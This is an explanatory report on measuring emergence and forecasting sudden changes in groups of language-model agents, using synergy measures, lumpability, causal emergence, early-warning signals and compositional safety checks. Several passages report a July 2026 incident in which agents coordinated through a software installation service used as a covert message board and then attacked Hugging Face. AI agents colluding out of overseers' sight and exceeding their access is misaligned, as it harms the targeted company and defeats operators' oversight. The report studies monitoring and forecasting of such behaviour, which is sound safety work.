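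Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups running Qwen3, a reasoning model, often got stuck before they could guess. An agent that had been told 8 was too low and 9 too high would keep rereading the instructions, looking for an integer in between, without considering that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line to the prompt that told agents to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

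### Rival definitions

The most basic objection is that researchers do not agree on what redundancy is. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches. Much of the dispute concerns a simple case, in which two sources are independent bits and the target is the pair of them. Intuitively, each source contributes 1 bit of unique information. Williams and Beer's definition instead gives 1 bit of redundancy, because each source supplies the same amount of information, though about different things. The equations then imply 1 bit of synergy as well.

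Adopting a rule called the identity axiom would ensure that independent sources have no redundancy in this case. But Rauh and colleagues proved in *Reconsidering unique information* (2014) that no measure can satisfy both this axiom and Williams and Beer's axioms while keeping every part non-negative. Some researchers therefore accept negative parts, while others reject the identity axiom.

This matters for agents because the emergence capacity test has the same form, with two agents' present actions as sources and the pair's next actions as the target. Suppose two agents never interact, and each repeats its last yes-or-no answer 90% of the time. Each agent's present answer provides 0.53 bits of information about its own next answer and none about the other's. Williams and Beer's measure and minimum mutual information nevertheless both give 0.53 bits of redundancy and 0.53 bits of synergy,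 so the agents would appear to be working together.

Riedl used these two measures. Liardi and colleagues note that both measures have this flaw, so agreement between them is weak confirmation. Riedl also describes minimum mutual information as the conservative choice for synergy because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But the equation for Syn − Red implies the opposite, since every excess bit of redundancy adds an excess bit of synergy.

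Sas and colleagues' correction has the same weakness when calculated with minimum mutual information, the measure they used. For three unrelated agents that never change their answers, with V as the list of all three answers, the uncorrected Ψ is a reasonable 3 − 3 = 0 bits, but the correction raises it to 2 bits.

Riedl and Rosas reply that the definitions often agree in practice, and they recommend reporting a second measure from a different family that could contradict the first. Rosas and colleagues point out that the uncorrected Ψ does not depend on which definition is chosen. That is an advantage, but it misses synergy wherever there is much redundancy.

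### Too many terms, too little data

The number of parts in a full decomposition grows extremely fast as the group gets larger, because redundancy and synergy can combine. With three agents, for example, the same information may be available either from the first agent alone or from the other two together.

| Agents | Parts in the full decomposition |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 166 |
| 5 | 7,579 |
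| 6 | 7,828,352 |

Riedl and Rosas call the full calculation intractable for six or more variables. Researchers can instead calculate only the parts they care about, use a coarser decomposition, analyse pairs and triplets, or calculate only the net balance of synergy and redundancy. Each option discards some information. *Multivariate information measures* (2011) notes that a negative net balance shows only that redundancy exceeds synergy, and both may be present.

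Estimates from short records are also biased upwards, because random coincidences look like information. If two agents each toss a coin for 21 rounds, their tosses in one round will appear to carry about 0.3 bits about their tosses in the next, by a standard approximation, although the true figure is zero. To correct for this, investigators usually shuffle the record many times, measure the apparent synergy in the shuffled versions, and subtract it from the original estimate.

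The shuffle has to preserve everything except the interaction, and each agent's habits (autocorrelation) make this difficult. Riedl's main text describes a shuffle that keeps each agent's dynamics intact. But the procedure in the appendix cuts the record into blocks of two rounds and reorders the blocks for all agents together, which also breaks up each agent's habits. For the two unrelated agents that repeat themselves 90% of the time, the apparent synergy in a long record would fall from 0.53 bits to about 0.14, and the difference would look like interaction. Shifting each agent's record by a different number of rounds would avoid this.

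The choice of group variable can decide the result too. In the even-or-odd example, an investigator who overlooked one of the ten agents and counted the yeses of the other nine would find Ψ = 0. Riedl and Rosas accept that the theory does not specify the parts, the target or the time step, and ask researchers to justify each choice and test an alternative. Riedl tested an alternative group variable by replacing the group's error with the combination of guesses that varied most.

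### Interdependence without ability, intent or danger

Riedl and Rosas propose calling a system's behaviour emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. This gives people who disagree about emergence something to measure, but it does not show whether the group is capable. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B found the target in only 5.5% to 14% of games, depending on the prompt, yet taken together they passed the emergence capacity test. Riedl did not compare the groups with a single agent, so the experiment does not show whether a team does better.

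Synergy also does not require intentions. Rosas and colleagues measured a Ψ of 0.58 in the Game of Life, where cells follow a fixed rule, using the types of moving pattern on the board as the group variable. Riedl warns against reading sophisticated cognition or consciousness into such results. They also leave the mechanism open, because simple interactions between pairs can produce a synergistic pattern in behaviour. To find the mechanism, an investigator has to intervene, for example by removing a link or an agent.

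A low score does not show that a group is safe. Agents that copy a harmful action from one another produce redundancy, which lowers Ψ. If every agent has settled permanently on the same harmful convention, their choices no longer vary, so the entropy of those choices and every measure calculated from it are zero.

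## When can a group be predicted without simulating its members?

A positive Ψ shows that a group variable holds some information about its own future. A forecaster would prefer a variable so complete that details about the members would not improve the forecast. Suppose 50 agents each hold one of two opinions. There are 2⁵⁰ ways to distribute the opinions, about a million billion, but only 51 possible values for the number of agents holding the first one. Replacing the full list of opinions with this number is called coarse-graining. It allows exact forecasts if the probabilities of the number's next value depend only on its present value.

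### When a count is enough

Banisch, Lima and Araújo (2012), in *Aggregation and Emergence in Agent-Based Models*, treat a group of simulated agents as a Markov chain, a process in which the present state fixes the probabilities of the next one. Each state lists what every agent is doing. If the process is still a Markov chain after someone merges states into larger classes, mathematicians call the chain lumpable for that grouping. The standard condition, from Kemeny and Snell, is that any two states x and x′ in the same class have the same total probability of moving into any given class B:

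Σ P(x, y) = Σ P(x′, y), summed over all states y in B

Four agents are enough to show a grouping that meets the condition and one that fails it. Two agents hold opinion A and two hold B. At each step, a program picks an agent at random, and that agent copies another one. If it can copy anyone, two of the three others disagree with it, so it changes its opinion with probability 2/3, whichever agents hold A. If the agents sit in a ring and copy only a neighbour, their order matters:

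| Arrangement | Number of A's falls | Stays the same | Rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can copy anyone | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Ring, in the order AABB | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Ring, in the order ABAB | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

Both rings contain two A's, so a forecaster who knows only the count cannot tell which row applies. According to *Markov Chain Aggregation for Simple Agent-Based Models on Symmetric Networks* (2012), the count in such opinion models remains a Markov chain only if all pairs of agents are equally likely to interact.

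A finer grouping can fix this failure. *The Probabilistic Structure of Discrete Agent-Based Models* (2014) shows that merging states works whenever they are related by a symmetry of the model, such as rotation or reflection. On the ring of four, this reduces 16 arrangements to six classes and keeps AABB separate from ABAB. For larger rings, the saving is modest compared with grouping by count. Twenty agents have about a million arrangements, which fall into 27,012 classes but only 21 possible counts.

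In the majority-following experiments, the count was enough to predict the group because the agents had no memory, ran the same model and saw the whole group. With 25 agents from each of two models, a forecaster would need two counts, one per model, with 676 possible combinations. In the naming game, the forecaster would need the number of agents with each possible memory and, on a network with hubs, the positions of any committed agents. When agents carry long histories of text, hardly any two are alike, so sorting them into a few groups is unlikely to give exact predictions.

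An inexact grouping can still be useful for short forecasts. If it misstates the probability of any event by at most one percentage point per step, the forecast is off by at most 10 points after 10 steps, but after 100 steps the limit is 100 points, which any forecast would meet. To look for such errors, an investigator can start a group repeatedly from different arrangements with the same group value, such as AABB and ABAB, and compare what happens next.

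### Can the group level have more causal influence?

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel goes beyond prediction and argues that a coarse description can capture causes better than a detailed one. In *When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016), the measure is effective information (EI). To calculate it, one imagines putting a system into each of its n states equally often, and takes the mutual information between the chosen state and the next one:

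EI = (1/n) Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ/p̄ⱼ)

Here pᵢⱼ is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and p̄ⱼ is the average of pᵢⱼ over all starting states i.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, give an example with four states. One can picture it as a job that moves among four agents. Whenever one of the first three has the job, each of those three is equally likely to have it next. The fourth agent keeps the job if it has it. Averaged over all starting points, each agent has the job next with probability 1/4. Starting with one of the first three narrows four possibilities to three, which is worth log₂(4/3) = 0.415 bits, and starting with the fourth narrows them to one, which is worth 2 bits. So

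EI = (3 × 0.415 + 2)/4 = 0.81 bits

If the first three states are merged into one, the system has two states and each always leads to itself. EI is then 1 bit, higher than before, although the description has fewer states. Hoel calls such a gain causal emergence. With seven mixing states instead of three, the detailed EI is only 0.55 bits. The detailed EI falls towards zero as the number of mixing states grows, while the merged EI stays at 1 bit. Hoel compares merging to an error-correcting code, which gets a message through a noisy channel reliably.

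Hoel takes this to mean that causal relationships at the higher level can be more informative, or more powerful, than those at the level below. That would answer a well-known philosophical argument that all causation happens at the lowest level and that minds, markets and teams therefore cause nothing.

### Where the extra information comes from

In the example, the extra 0.19 bits come from the choice of interventions. The detailed calculation starts the job with the fourth agent a quarter of the time, and the merged calculation does so half of the time. If both use the same starting frequencies, the difference disappears:

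| How often the job starts with the fourth agent | Detailed description | Merged description |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

When the interventions are fixed, merging states cannot increase mutual information, so any gain in effective information (EI) depends on changing how often each state occurs.

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object that these frequencies come from the investigator and may have nothing to do with the system. They argue that EI shows at most what a system could achieve with the right inputs, and that whether it receives those inputs is an empirical question.

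They also found that maximising EI can merge states with different effects. In one system, the probability of moving to state 3, which is permanent, is 20% from state 1 and 10% from state 2. Merging states 1 and 2 raises EI slightly, from 0.6787 to 0.6788 bits. If state 3 were a serious failure, the merged description would put the risk at 15% from either state. This grouping is not lumpable, so a higher EI does not guarantee a better forecast.

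The reverse happens in another of their examples, where the first two of three states each lead to the third with probability 50%. Merging those two is lumpable, so it gives exact forecasts over any number of steps. Maximising EI over one step merges them, but maximising it over two steps keeps them separate. The "emergent" level therefore depends on how often the investigator measures the system.

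Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, accepts that a coarse description can be more informative but denies that this gives the higher level new causal powers. Any intervention on a group is also an intervention on its members. Moving the job into the merged state, for example, means handing it to a particular agent. On this view, only a better explanation emerges, but that still helps an operator know which quantities to watch and adjust.

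### The 2025 revision

Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, concedes that the first version depended on uniform interventions, picked out only one higher level and missed some cases of causation at the higher level. The new version measures how reliably causes lead to particular effects (determinism) and how much different causes lead to the same effects (degeneracy). With n states, its score is

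determinism − degeneracy = EI/log₂ n

if the interventions are uniform. The job example scores 0.81/2 = 0.41 in full detail. Merging two of the three mixing agents raises the score to 0.58, and merging all three raises it to 1. Hoel credits each level with the gain it adds, here 0.17 and 0.42, so the detailed level keeps its own contribution of 0.41. If the gains are spread over many levels, Hoel calls the system more complex.

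Hoel also requires each level to be consistent with the one below. A merged description must give the same results as the detailed one for the next five steps from every starting state. This would rule out the grouping that put the risk of failure at 15%.

Hoel reports that the revised measure can show gains even with the frequencies that occur naturally in the system. In the job example, if the job starts with the fourth agent 25% of the time at both levels, both descriptions carry 0.81 bits, but the merged score is 0.81/1 and the detailed score is 0.81/2. The merged score is twice as high because its maximum is smaller. The revised measure thus depends less on the interventions, but in this case it measures how economical a description is, which fits Dewhurst's interpretation.

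Searching for the best levels also takes a lot of computation. *Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) extends the method to every possible grouping and assumes that all transition probabilities are known. Three agents with two opinions each have 8 joint states, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways. A fourth agent raises that number to about 10 billion. For larger systems, Jansma and Hoel sample promising groupings instead of checking them all, but for a team of language-model agents, even listing the states is infeasible.

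### When the group level runs as if by itself

A programmer can write c = a + b without knowing what each transistor is doing. *Software in the natural world* (Rosas, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) examines when a natural system also has a level that follows its own rules, whatever the details underneath.

One requirement is informational closure. The past of the group variable Z must predict its future as well as the full record X of the members does:

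I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z)

Causal closure requires that every difference between the members' histories that matters for Z's future also shows up in Z's own history. Rosas and colleagues prove that these two conditions are equivalent. When they hold, an operator who can set Z has as much control over its future as the system allows.

Computational closure concerns the simplest models that predict each level as well as possible. Such a model treats two histories as the same state if they lead to the same forecasts. A level is computationally closed if merging states of the members' model yields the group's model. Informational closure implies computational closure, but the reverse is not true, because a computationally closed variable may still omit details that would improve its forecast. A level must be informationally closed to be predictable and controllable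 as if it ran by itself. Informational closure holds exactly when the states of the members' model are lumpable regardless of how the system starts.

A classic model of a gas, restated here with agents, meets this condition. Forty agents are each in one of two chat rooms. At every step, a program picks an agent at random and moves it to the other room with probability q. If z agents are in the first room, z falls by one with probability qz/40 and rises by one with probability q(40 − z)/40. The agents' identities do not matter, so the 41 possible values of z can replace about a trillion arrangements. An operator who wants to change how many agents are in each room can move any of them, as long as the number moved is right. Rosas and colleagues apply the same reasoning to simulations of refugees moving between camps. Under certain conditions, tracking the number of people in each camp is enough,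 and the amount of computation then depends mainly on the number of camps.

A variable can be closed and still be useless. If one part of a system is noise, its past predicts its future as well as the full record does, because neither predicts anything. A variable that never changes is also closed. An investigator should therefore check that the variable changes and predicts something, as the even-or-odd count of ten agents' answers did. The guarantee about control also requires a complete record of the members. If the logs include the agents' messages but not their private notes, closure is only evidence that the variable predicts well.

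### Which variables replace the details?

This makes precise the demand by Krakauer and colleagues that a claim of emergence name the simpler variables that replace the details. An abrupt improvement alone does not meet that demand. A computer program may work only once its last component is in place, but that jump in performance does not mean that anyone has found a simpler description of the program.

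The majority-following experiments come close to meeting this demand. They provide a group variable (the difference between the camps' shares), a local mechanism (each agent's response to the majority) and a formula that predicts whether a group will keep an opinion. The July 2026 incident does not meet it yet. The share of agents attacking Hugging Face jumped within hours, but nobody has shown that knowing the share at one time would have been enough to predict it at the next. A forecaster might also have needed to know which agents had read about the breakthrough and how much of their budgets remained. The jump mattered for safety whether or not it counts as emergence in this sense.

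Krakauer and colleagues' standard is demanding, and a group can be dangerous without meeting it. The standard is mainly useful for separating whether a group has changed from whether anyone has a simple theory of the change, two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the word "emergent".

### Undecidable lattices and irreducible automata

One result from physics seems to set general limits on prediction, and another seems to remove them. In *More Really is Different*, Gu and colleagues (2008) studied the Ising model of a magnet on an infinite square grid. They constructed grids that imitate a computer, so that some large-scale properties depend on the outcome of a computation that may never end. No single procedure can determine the outcome of every such computation. Many large-scale properties are therefore undecidable, meaning that no method can calculate them in every case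 from the interactions between the parts.

The result depends on the grid being infinite, just as perfectly sharp phase transitions require an infinite system. A group with a finite number of agents and a finite amount of memory has finitely many states, so a long enough calculation can in principle answer any question about it, though the calculation may be far too long to carry out. Undecidability also rules out only a method that works for every case, so a particular grid or group may still be easy to predict. If agents could write files without limit, questions about their entire future might again be undecidable, but questions about their next thousand steps would still be decidable.

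The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can learn its outcome faster than by running it, an idea close to Bedau's weak emergence. He suggested that irreducibility is why complex systems seem so hard to predict. Israeli and Goldenfeld reached a more hopeful result in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They studied cellular automata, rows of cells that change according to their neighbours' states, and looked for simpler rules that describe the same patterns on a larger scale.

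*Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) explains when a new rule can predict a cellular automaton's behaviour at a larger scale. Coarse-graining the starting pattern and then applying the new rule must give the same result as running the original rule and then coarse-graining. This is the deterministic counterpart of lumpability. Such rules exist for automata in all of Wolfram's classes, including rule 110, which can carry out any computation. At the larger scale, rule 110 became much simpler and predictable. The new rule does not predict what each cell will do, so finding that out may still require running the original rule.

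A group of agents may therefore be predictable even if its members are not, but a given team may still lack a useful group variable. The cells of an automaton are identical and follow a short, exactly known rule, whereas agents answer partly at random, accumulate different histories and can change who they talk to. Each team therefore needs its own test. Flint and colleagues' table of memories passed one such test, a comparison with live groups. The majority's lead failed such a test in Rajasekaran and Vasileiou's experiment because the number of participants also mattered.

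## Can a sudden change be forecast before it happens?

A forecaster who has a good group variable can try to calculate where the group will change. The most direct method is to measure how a single agent's answers depend on what other agents tell it, put that response into a model of the group, and compute the threshold. The forecaster then tests whether groups not used in the measurements change at that threshold. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026), Andreoni and colleagues showed in 2021 that measurable features of a human population can predict its tipping point.

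### From one agent's answers to a group's threshold

Fukushima (2026), in *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding*, followed these steps with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. In 31,824 separate queries, the model read a claim about the climate, usually a false one, along with up to 12 messages for and against it, and judged whether the claim was true. The log-odds of a correct answer (the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) roughly followed

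log-odds = h + aₖ l − bₖ (k − l)

k is the number of messages, l is the number that argue for the correct answer, and h is the log-odds before the agent reads any messages. The weights aₖ and bₖ shrink as k grows. A correct message adds 2.11 to the log-odds when it is the only message, but only 0.23 when it is one of 12.

Fukushima then considered groups of 32 agents, each reading messages from a random selection of the others. If a share x of the agents is right, a message argues for the right answer with probability x, and the formula gives the expected share that is right in the next round. Often the group can settle into either of two states, with most agents right or most agents wrong, depending on whether the initial share of correct agents is above or below a critical value.

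The calculation implied that the wrong state would disappear if agents read fewer than 6.4 messages on average, because they would then rely more on their own leaning towards the right answer. Fukushima recorded this prediction before running any group, and it failed. Over 1,414 runs, the correct side won fewer than half the runs in every condition. Even when 24 of the 32 agents started out right, the group ended up right in only 28% to 45% of runs. When at most eight started out right and agents read about four messages each, the wrong side still won 75% of runs.

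The main cause was the baseline h, which averaged 0.94 for the claims used in the measurements but only 0.16 to 0.55 for the four claims that the groups discussed. With eight messages, each correct one adds 0.31 to an agent's log-odds of being right and each wrong one subtracts 0.51, so an even split lowers the log-odds by 0.8. An agent with h = 0.94 is still right 53% of the time after an even split, so an evenly divided group drifts towards the truth. With h = 0.35, the agent is right only 39% of the time and the group drifts away from the truth. When Fukushima gave each claim its own baseline and kept the weights, the model reproduced the final shares with a typical error of nine percentage points.

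The baseline depended on wording. When Fukushima rewrote the four false claims to deny what they had asserted, so that agreeing became the correct answer, groups ended up 98% to 100% right, compared with 0% to 43% for the original claims. Groups of this model tended to agree with whatever the claim asserted, so a forecaster has to measure the baseline on the exact wording the group will discuss. A similar doubt applies to Kim and colleagues' predictions of the best team arrangement, which they tested only on benchmarks they had also used for fitting.

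With a second model, Qwen3 8B, Fukushima measured the baseline separately for each claim, and the predictions were much better. For one claim, the predicted critical share was 70% to 71%, and the observed share was 69% to 75%, depending on how much the agents read. Eight further claims were each tested at two levels of reading, giving 16 conditions. The predictions were correct about whether a critical share existed in 15 of them. In the 11 conditions where one was observed, the prediction was off by an average of four percentage points, or slightly more than one agent in a group of 32.

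This is the best evidence so far that measurements on isolated agents can locate a group's threshold, but the observed thresholds are imprecise because each of the 16 conditions had only 16 runs. Fukushima used only single-agent data for the final predictions but computed them after the group runs, and the one numerical threshold predicted in advance was wrong. The successful predictions concern where a group has to start when the amount of reading is fixed. No group has yet shown the predicted disappearance of the wrong state as agents read less.

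### Rules measured in the group itself

De Nobili and colleagues, in *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, describe an agent with two numbers. In their version of the naming game, each agent keeps a list of words, and a listener answers yes or no when a speaker proposes one. After a yes, both agents delete all their other words. After a no, the listener adds the word if it is new. Let π be the probability of a yes to a word already on the list, and φ the probability of a yes to a new word. When two words compete, one word's lead u changes at the rate

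du/dt = (z/2)(3π − 2φ − 1)u

where z is the share of agents holding both words. The group should agree if 3π − 2φ − 1 is positive. A listener that accepts every word on its list and no others scores 2, the maximum.

For Phi-3 14B, the formula got the effect of the sampling temperature wrong. At the highest temperature, the score was about −0.1, so groups should have stayed divided, but groups of 150 agreed quickly. At the lowest temperature, the score was 1.25, which clearly predicted agreement, but groups were still using about seven words after 90,000 interactions. Their agents had accumulated up to 34 words each, while the formula covers only two. De Nobili and colleagues suggest that the first error may be due to group size, since the threshold is sharp only in an infinite group. They measured π and φ during the group runs, so this was not yet a forecast, but they propose measuring both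 beforehand with a few test prompts.

In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) ran over 10,000 groups, mostly of 32 agents, which discussed mathematics problems or political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a rule in which an agent's next opinion depends on its own leaning and on a weighted sum of its neighbours' opinions, with different weights for friendly and unfriendly neighbours. They then tested the rule on questions and networks that they had held back. Given only the starting opinions, it predicted later ones with a balanced accuracy of 61% to 77%, where guessing gives 50%. It beat the best of three simple alternatives, such as assuming that no agent changes its opinion, by 0.1 to 13 percentage points.

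Part of the remaining error is unavoidable, because exact repeats of a group often ended differently. The rule was better at predicting how often each kind of outcome occurs, and its estimates of the shares of groups that kept, lost or reversed their initial majority were off by only three to five percentage points on average. Forecasts for small groups may therefore have to be probabilities. The rule worked about as well on mixed groups of 64 agents running GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the approach is not limited to small or old models.

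Fukushima reanalysed the mathematics data and found that differences between questions accounted for 50% to 99.5% of the variation in how many agents started out right, depending on the model. More agents both start and finish with the right answer on easy questions, so the two would be correlated even if agents never influenced each other. To find a critical initial share, an experimenter therefore has to assign the starting opinions, as Fukushima did.

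### Slow recovery as a warning

Ecologists and climate scientists often cannot measure how each part of a system responds, so they look for warning signs in records of the whole system's behaviour. One sign is critical slowing down, in which a system takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it approaches certain kinds of threshold. Scheffer and colleagues reviewed these signs in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009).

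In the majority-following model, for example, a small lead m shrinks at the rate (1 − β)m when the majority force β is below 1. So it falls to 37% of its initial size after 1/(1 − β) updates per agent, and this recovery time grows without limit as β approaches 1.

Slow recovery raises both autocorrelation and variance. Autocorrelation, the correlation between the lead in one round and in the next, rises because the group still looks much as it did a round earlier. It equals e^(−(1−β)). Variance rises because new random disturbances arrive before the old ones have faded. In a large group of N agents, the variance of m is about 1/[N(1 − β)].

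| Majority force β | Recovery time (updates per agent) | Autocorrelation | Variance, compared with independent agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.61 | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 times |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.99 | 100 times |

An operator could watch these signs rise without knowing β or even that conformity was the cause. But the signs are less clear in small groups. For 50 agents at β = 0.99, the formula gives a variance of 2, which is impossible because m always lies between −1 and 1.

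El and colleagues used variance to locate a threshold in their fitted model. They varied the randomness of the simulated agents' choices and looked for the level at which the group's average opinion fluctuated most. On average, the groups' actual randomness was below this level for every model and type of question, which fits the observation that agents' opinions hardened as they talked. But the peak in fluctuation came from simulations, so it doesn't show that live groups give a warning before a sudden change.

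Tests on language-model agents are rare. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated communities that started with 25 GPT-4o agents, which had to gather resources to survive. It estimated each community's stable population, and the lower level beneath which a community tends to collapse, from the average change in population at each population size. The gap between these two levels was 19 agents in ordinary communities. It narrowed to 5.4 when prompts told the agents to reject benevolence and to 11.2 when they rejected power, but widened to 21.4 when they rejected tradition.

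Autocorrelation followed the same pattern. It was 0.985 in ordinary communities, 0.993 and 0.989 in the two more fragile kinds, and 0.958 in the sturdier one. If recovery is exponential, an autocorrelation of 0.985 corresponds to a recovery time of about 66 simulated days and 0.993 to about 142, so a tiny error in the autocorrelation changes the estimate a lot. Zhang and colleagues also compared communities with different fixed values rather than following one community towards a threshold. Nobody appears to have used slowing down to forecast a sudden change in a group of language-model agents before it happened.

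### Missed warnings and false alarms

Some sudden changes come without this kind of warning. Suppose a group of 50 agents has β = 1.2, so that about 83% of them hold the same opinion. Chance will occasionally overturn the majority even though β stays the same. Recovery time does not increase before such a flip, because the group is not approaching a threshold.

An abrupt change in conditions also leaves no time for a warning. In the July 2026 incident, the attack on Hugging Face grew rapidly after one agent found a way to reach some of the company's data. The share of agents taking part would probably not have shown slowing down beforehand, because the trigger was information that the agents did not yet have.

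Short records also make forecasting harder. The statistical error in an autocorrelation ρ estimated from n rounds is roughly √((1 − ρ²)/n). With eight rounds, the length of most of the experiments above, the error at ρ = 0.61 is about 0.28, so an operator could hardly distinguish β = 0.5 from β = 0.9. With 100 rounds the error falls to about 0.08, but β has to stay nearly constant throughout. Even a long record may not help if the system has many interacting variables. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) gives examples in which the usual signs appear only very close to the threshold.

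False alarms are harder to notice, because researchers tend to study systems they already know collapsed. Suppose a sign appears before 80% of collapses and in 20% of weeks without one. If 10 weeks in 1,000 end in collapse, the sign gives eight correct alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 4% of alarms are right. Someone who examined just the ten collapses would conclude the sign works well.

Studying only systems that collapsed can produce false warning signs, as Boettiger and Hastings described in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy* (2012). In simulations where only chance causes collapse, the runs that collapse are those that happened to drift towards the edge, and this drift can look like critical slowing down. A fair test therefore has to include systems that might have collapsed but didn't. More recently, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide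 actionable early warnings* (2026) reported a negative result for honey bee colonies.

A correct alarm also gives little information about how bad the change will be. In the majority-following model, recovery slows as β approaches 1, just as it would before a catastrophic jump, but the lead grows continuously from zero as β passes 1.

### From small groups to large ones

To predict what thousands of agents will do, developers can fit a curve to results from small groups and extend it. De Nobili and colleagues used groups of 50 to 150 agents and modelled the number of interactions needed for agreement as a power of group size. For Phi-3, the exponent was 1.59 ± 0.47, so a group 100 times larger would need anywhere from about 170 to about 13,000 times as many interactions, a range too wide for planning.

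A curve based on small groups can also miss a threshold, because the threshold is blurred in groups of that size. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) attributes this blurring to random fluctuations, which largely cancel out in a large group. A change that looks gradual in a pilot may therefore be abrupt in the full system.

Researchers can calculate a large group's behaviour from its members' responses, without extrapolating a curve. Passaro and colleagues could simulate populations too large to run with live models by reusing the response probabilities from *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. This works if an agent's situation doesn't change with group size, as in the naming game, where each agent meets one partner at a time.

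When agents see the whole group, their response may change with its size, as it did for the older models, whose majority force was weaker when the list of opinions was long. A forecaster can still measure the response to a group of 1,000 without running 1,000 agents, by giving one agent a list of 1,000 invented opinions. This measurement leaves out whatever real agents would add, such as arguments, notes and a choice of whom to contact.

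### Forecasting a single model's next ability

A group's threshold can also move when its developer replaces the model, so forecasts of what the next model can do matter for groups too. But when every existing model scores at chance, there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, created one by fine-tuning weak models, which means training them further on examples of the task. The ability then appeared at a higher loss, that is, in a less capable model. The more examples they used, the earlier it appeared.

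They described a model's score as flat until its loss L falls below a threshold E, and rising in a straight line after that:

score = B + A max(E − L, 0)

The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D:

E = c (log D)^γ + C

They fitted the constants to fine-tuned models and then reduced D to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gives the loss at which a model should show the ability without fine-tuning.

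They fitted the curve to versions of a model with 3 billion parameters, saved at different stages of training, and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tests, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss. They then left out the stronger versions to see how early the method would have worked:

| Test | How far ahead the forecast worked, in training computation |
|---|---|
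| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammar) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 1.9 times |

The GSM8K figure comes from the earliest forecast that succeeded, and a later one narrowly missed. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Llama 2 would begin to solve a set of difficult programming problems at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this, because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion. By comparison, they note that OpenAI had predicted results from models trained with a thousandth of the computation, but only for abilities the smaller models already showed.

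The fine-tuning method needs an already identified task and examples to train on. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may help less when an agent has to combine many skills, as teamwork often requires.

A similar method might work for groups. Instead of fine-tuning, an experimenter could add committed agents and record how many it takes to tip the group as some condition changes. If that number falls steadily, extrapolating it to zero would forecast when the group will tip by itself. The shrinking gap in Zhang and colleagues' more fragile communities suggests that such a trend may exist, but the idea is untested.

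### What the forecaster has to know beforehand

The methods differ in how much they require someone to have worked out in advance:

| Method | Group variable | Control parameter | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent's response, put into a group model | Needed | Needed | Measurements on the same task and wording |
| Rule fitted to group runs | Needed | Needed only to locate a threshold | Many runs of similar groups |
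| Slowing down | Needed | Not needed, but it must change slowly | A long record and a comparison with quiet periods |
| Extrapolation by size | Needed | Group size | The same mechanism at every size |
| Fine-tuned weaker models | A task score instead | Training loss | Examples of the task |

Checking whether a group is slowing down requires the least theory, so it is the natural choice when nobody knows what is pushing the group towards a threshold. Calculating from single agents requires the most theory, but it is the only one of these methods that can give a threshold before any group has run.

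None of these methods helps with a change that nobody has thought to measure. Before the July incident, OpenAI had no obvious reason to count how many agents were using a software installation service as a message board. A broader measure, such as the amount of data passing between supposedly isolated agents, would pick up many kinds of unplanned cooperation. It would probably have revealed the message board within hours of the first message. That would have been detection rather than a forecast, but it would have come more than two days before the attack began.

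## What can be proved about how a group will behave?

Proving that each member of a group is safe doesn't prove that the group is safe.

Suppose a company keeps a copy of a document on each of two servers. Each server has a cleaning agent whose only rule is to delete its server's copy if the other server also has one. Either agent working alone leaves one copy. When both work at the same time, each can see the other's copy and then delete its own, so the document is lost even though both agents followed their rules. If the agents take turns, the document survives, because the second agent finds no other copy and keeps its own.

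Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, gives a general form of such failures. The model consists of capabilities and rules about which capabilities produce further ones. If every rule has only one prerequisite, combining two safe agents is always safe, because one of them could already reach alone any forbidden result they could reach together. A single rule with two prerequisites can make the combination unsafe. In the example, the prerequisites are the two deletions and the forbidden result is the loss of the document. Spera found rules with several prerequisites in 42.6% of 900 recorded runs from two public benchmarks. The runs were ordinary tool use, so the figure shows that such combinations are common, but not that they are often dangerous.

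To check a group, one lists what its members can do, then keeps adding whatever the rules let them produce until nothing new appears. If the rules are complete and the forbidden result is not on the final list, the group cannot reach it. A group that fails the check may still be safe, because the check ignores timing and would flag the two cleaners even if they always took turns. Spera also claims that it is computationally hard to recognise a minimal dangerous combination, one that stops being dangerous if any capability is removed. This appears to be a mistake, because one can repeat the same fast check with each capability left out in turn.

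### Adding up the members' risks

If agent i fails with probability pᵢ, then

P(at least one agent fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

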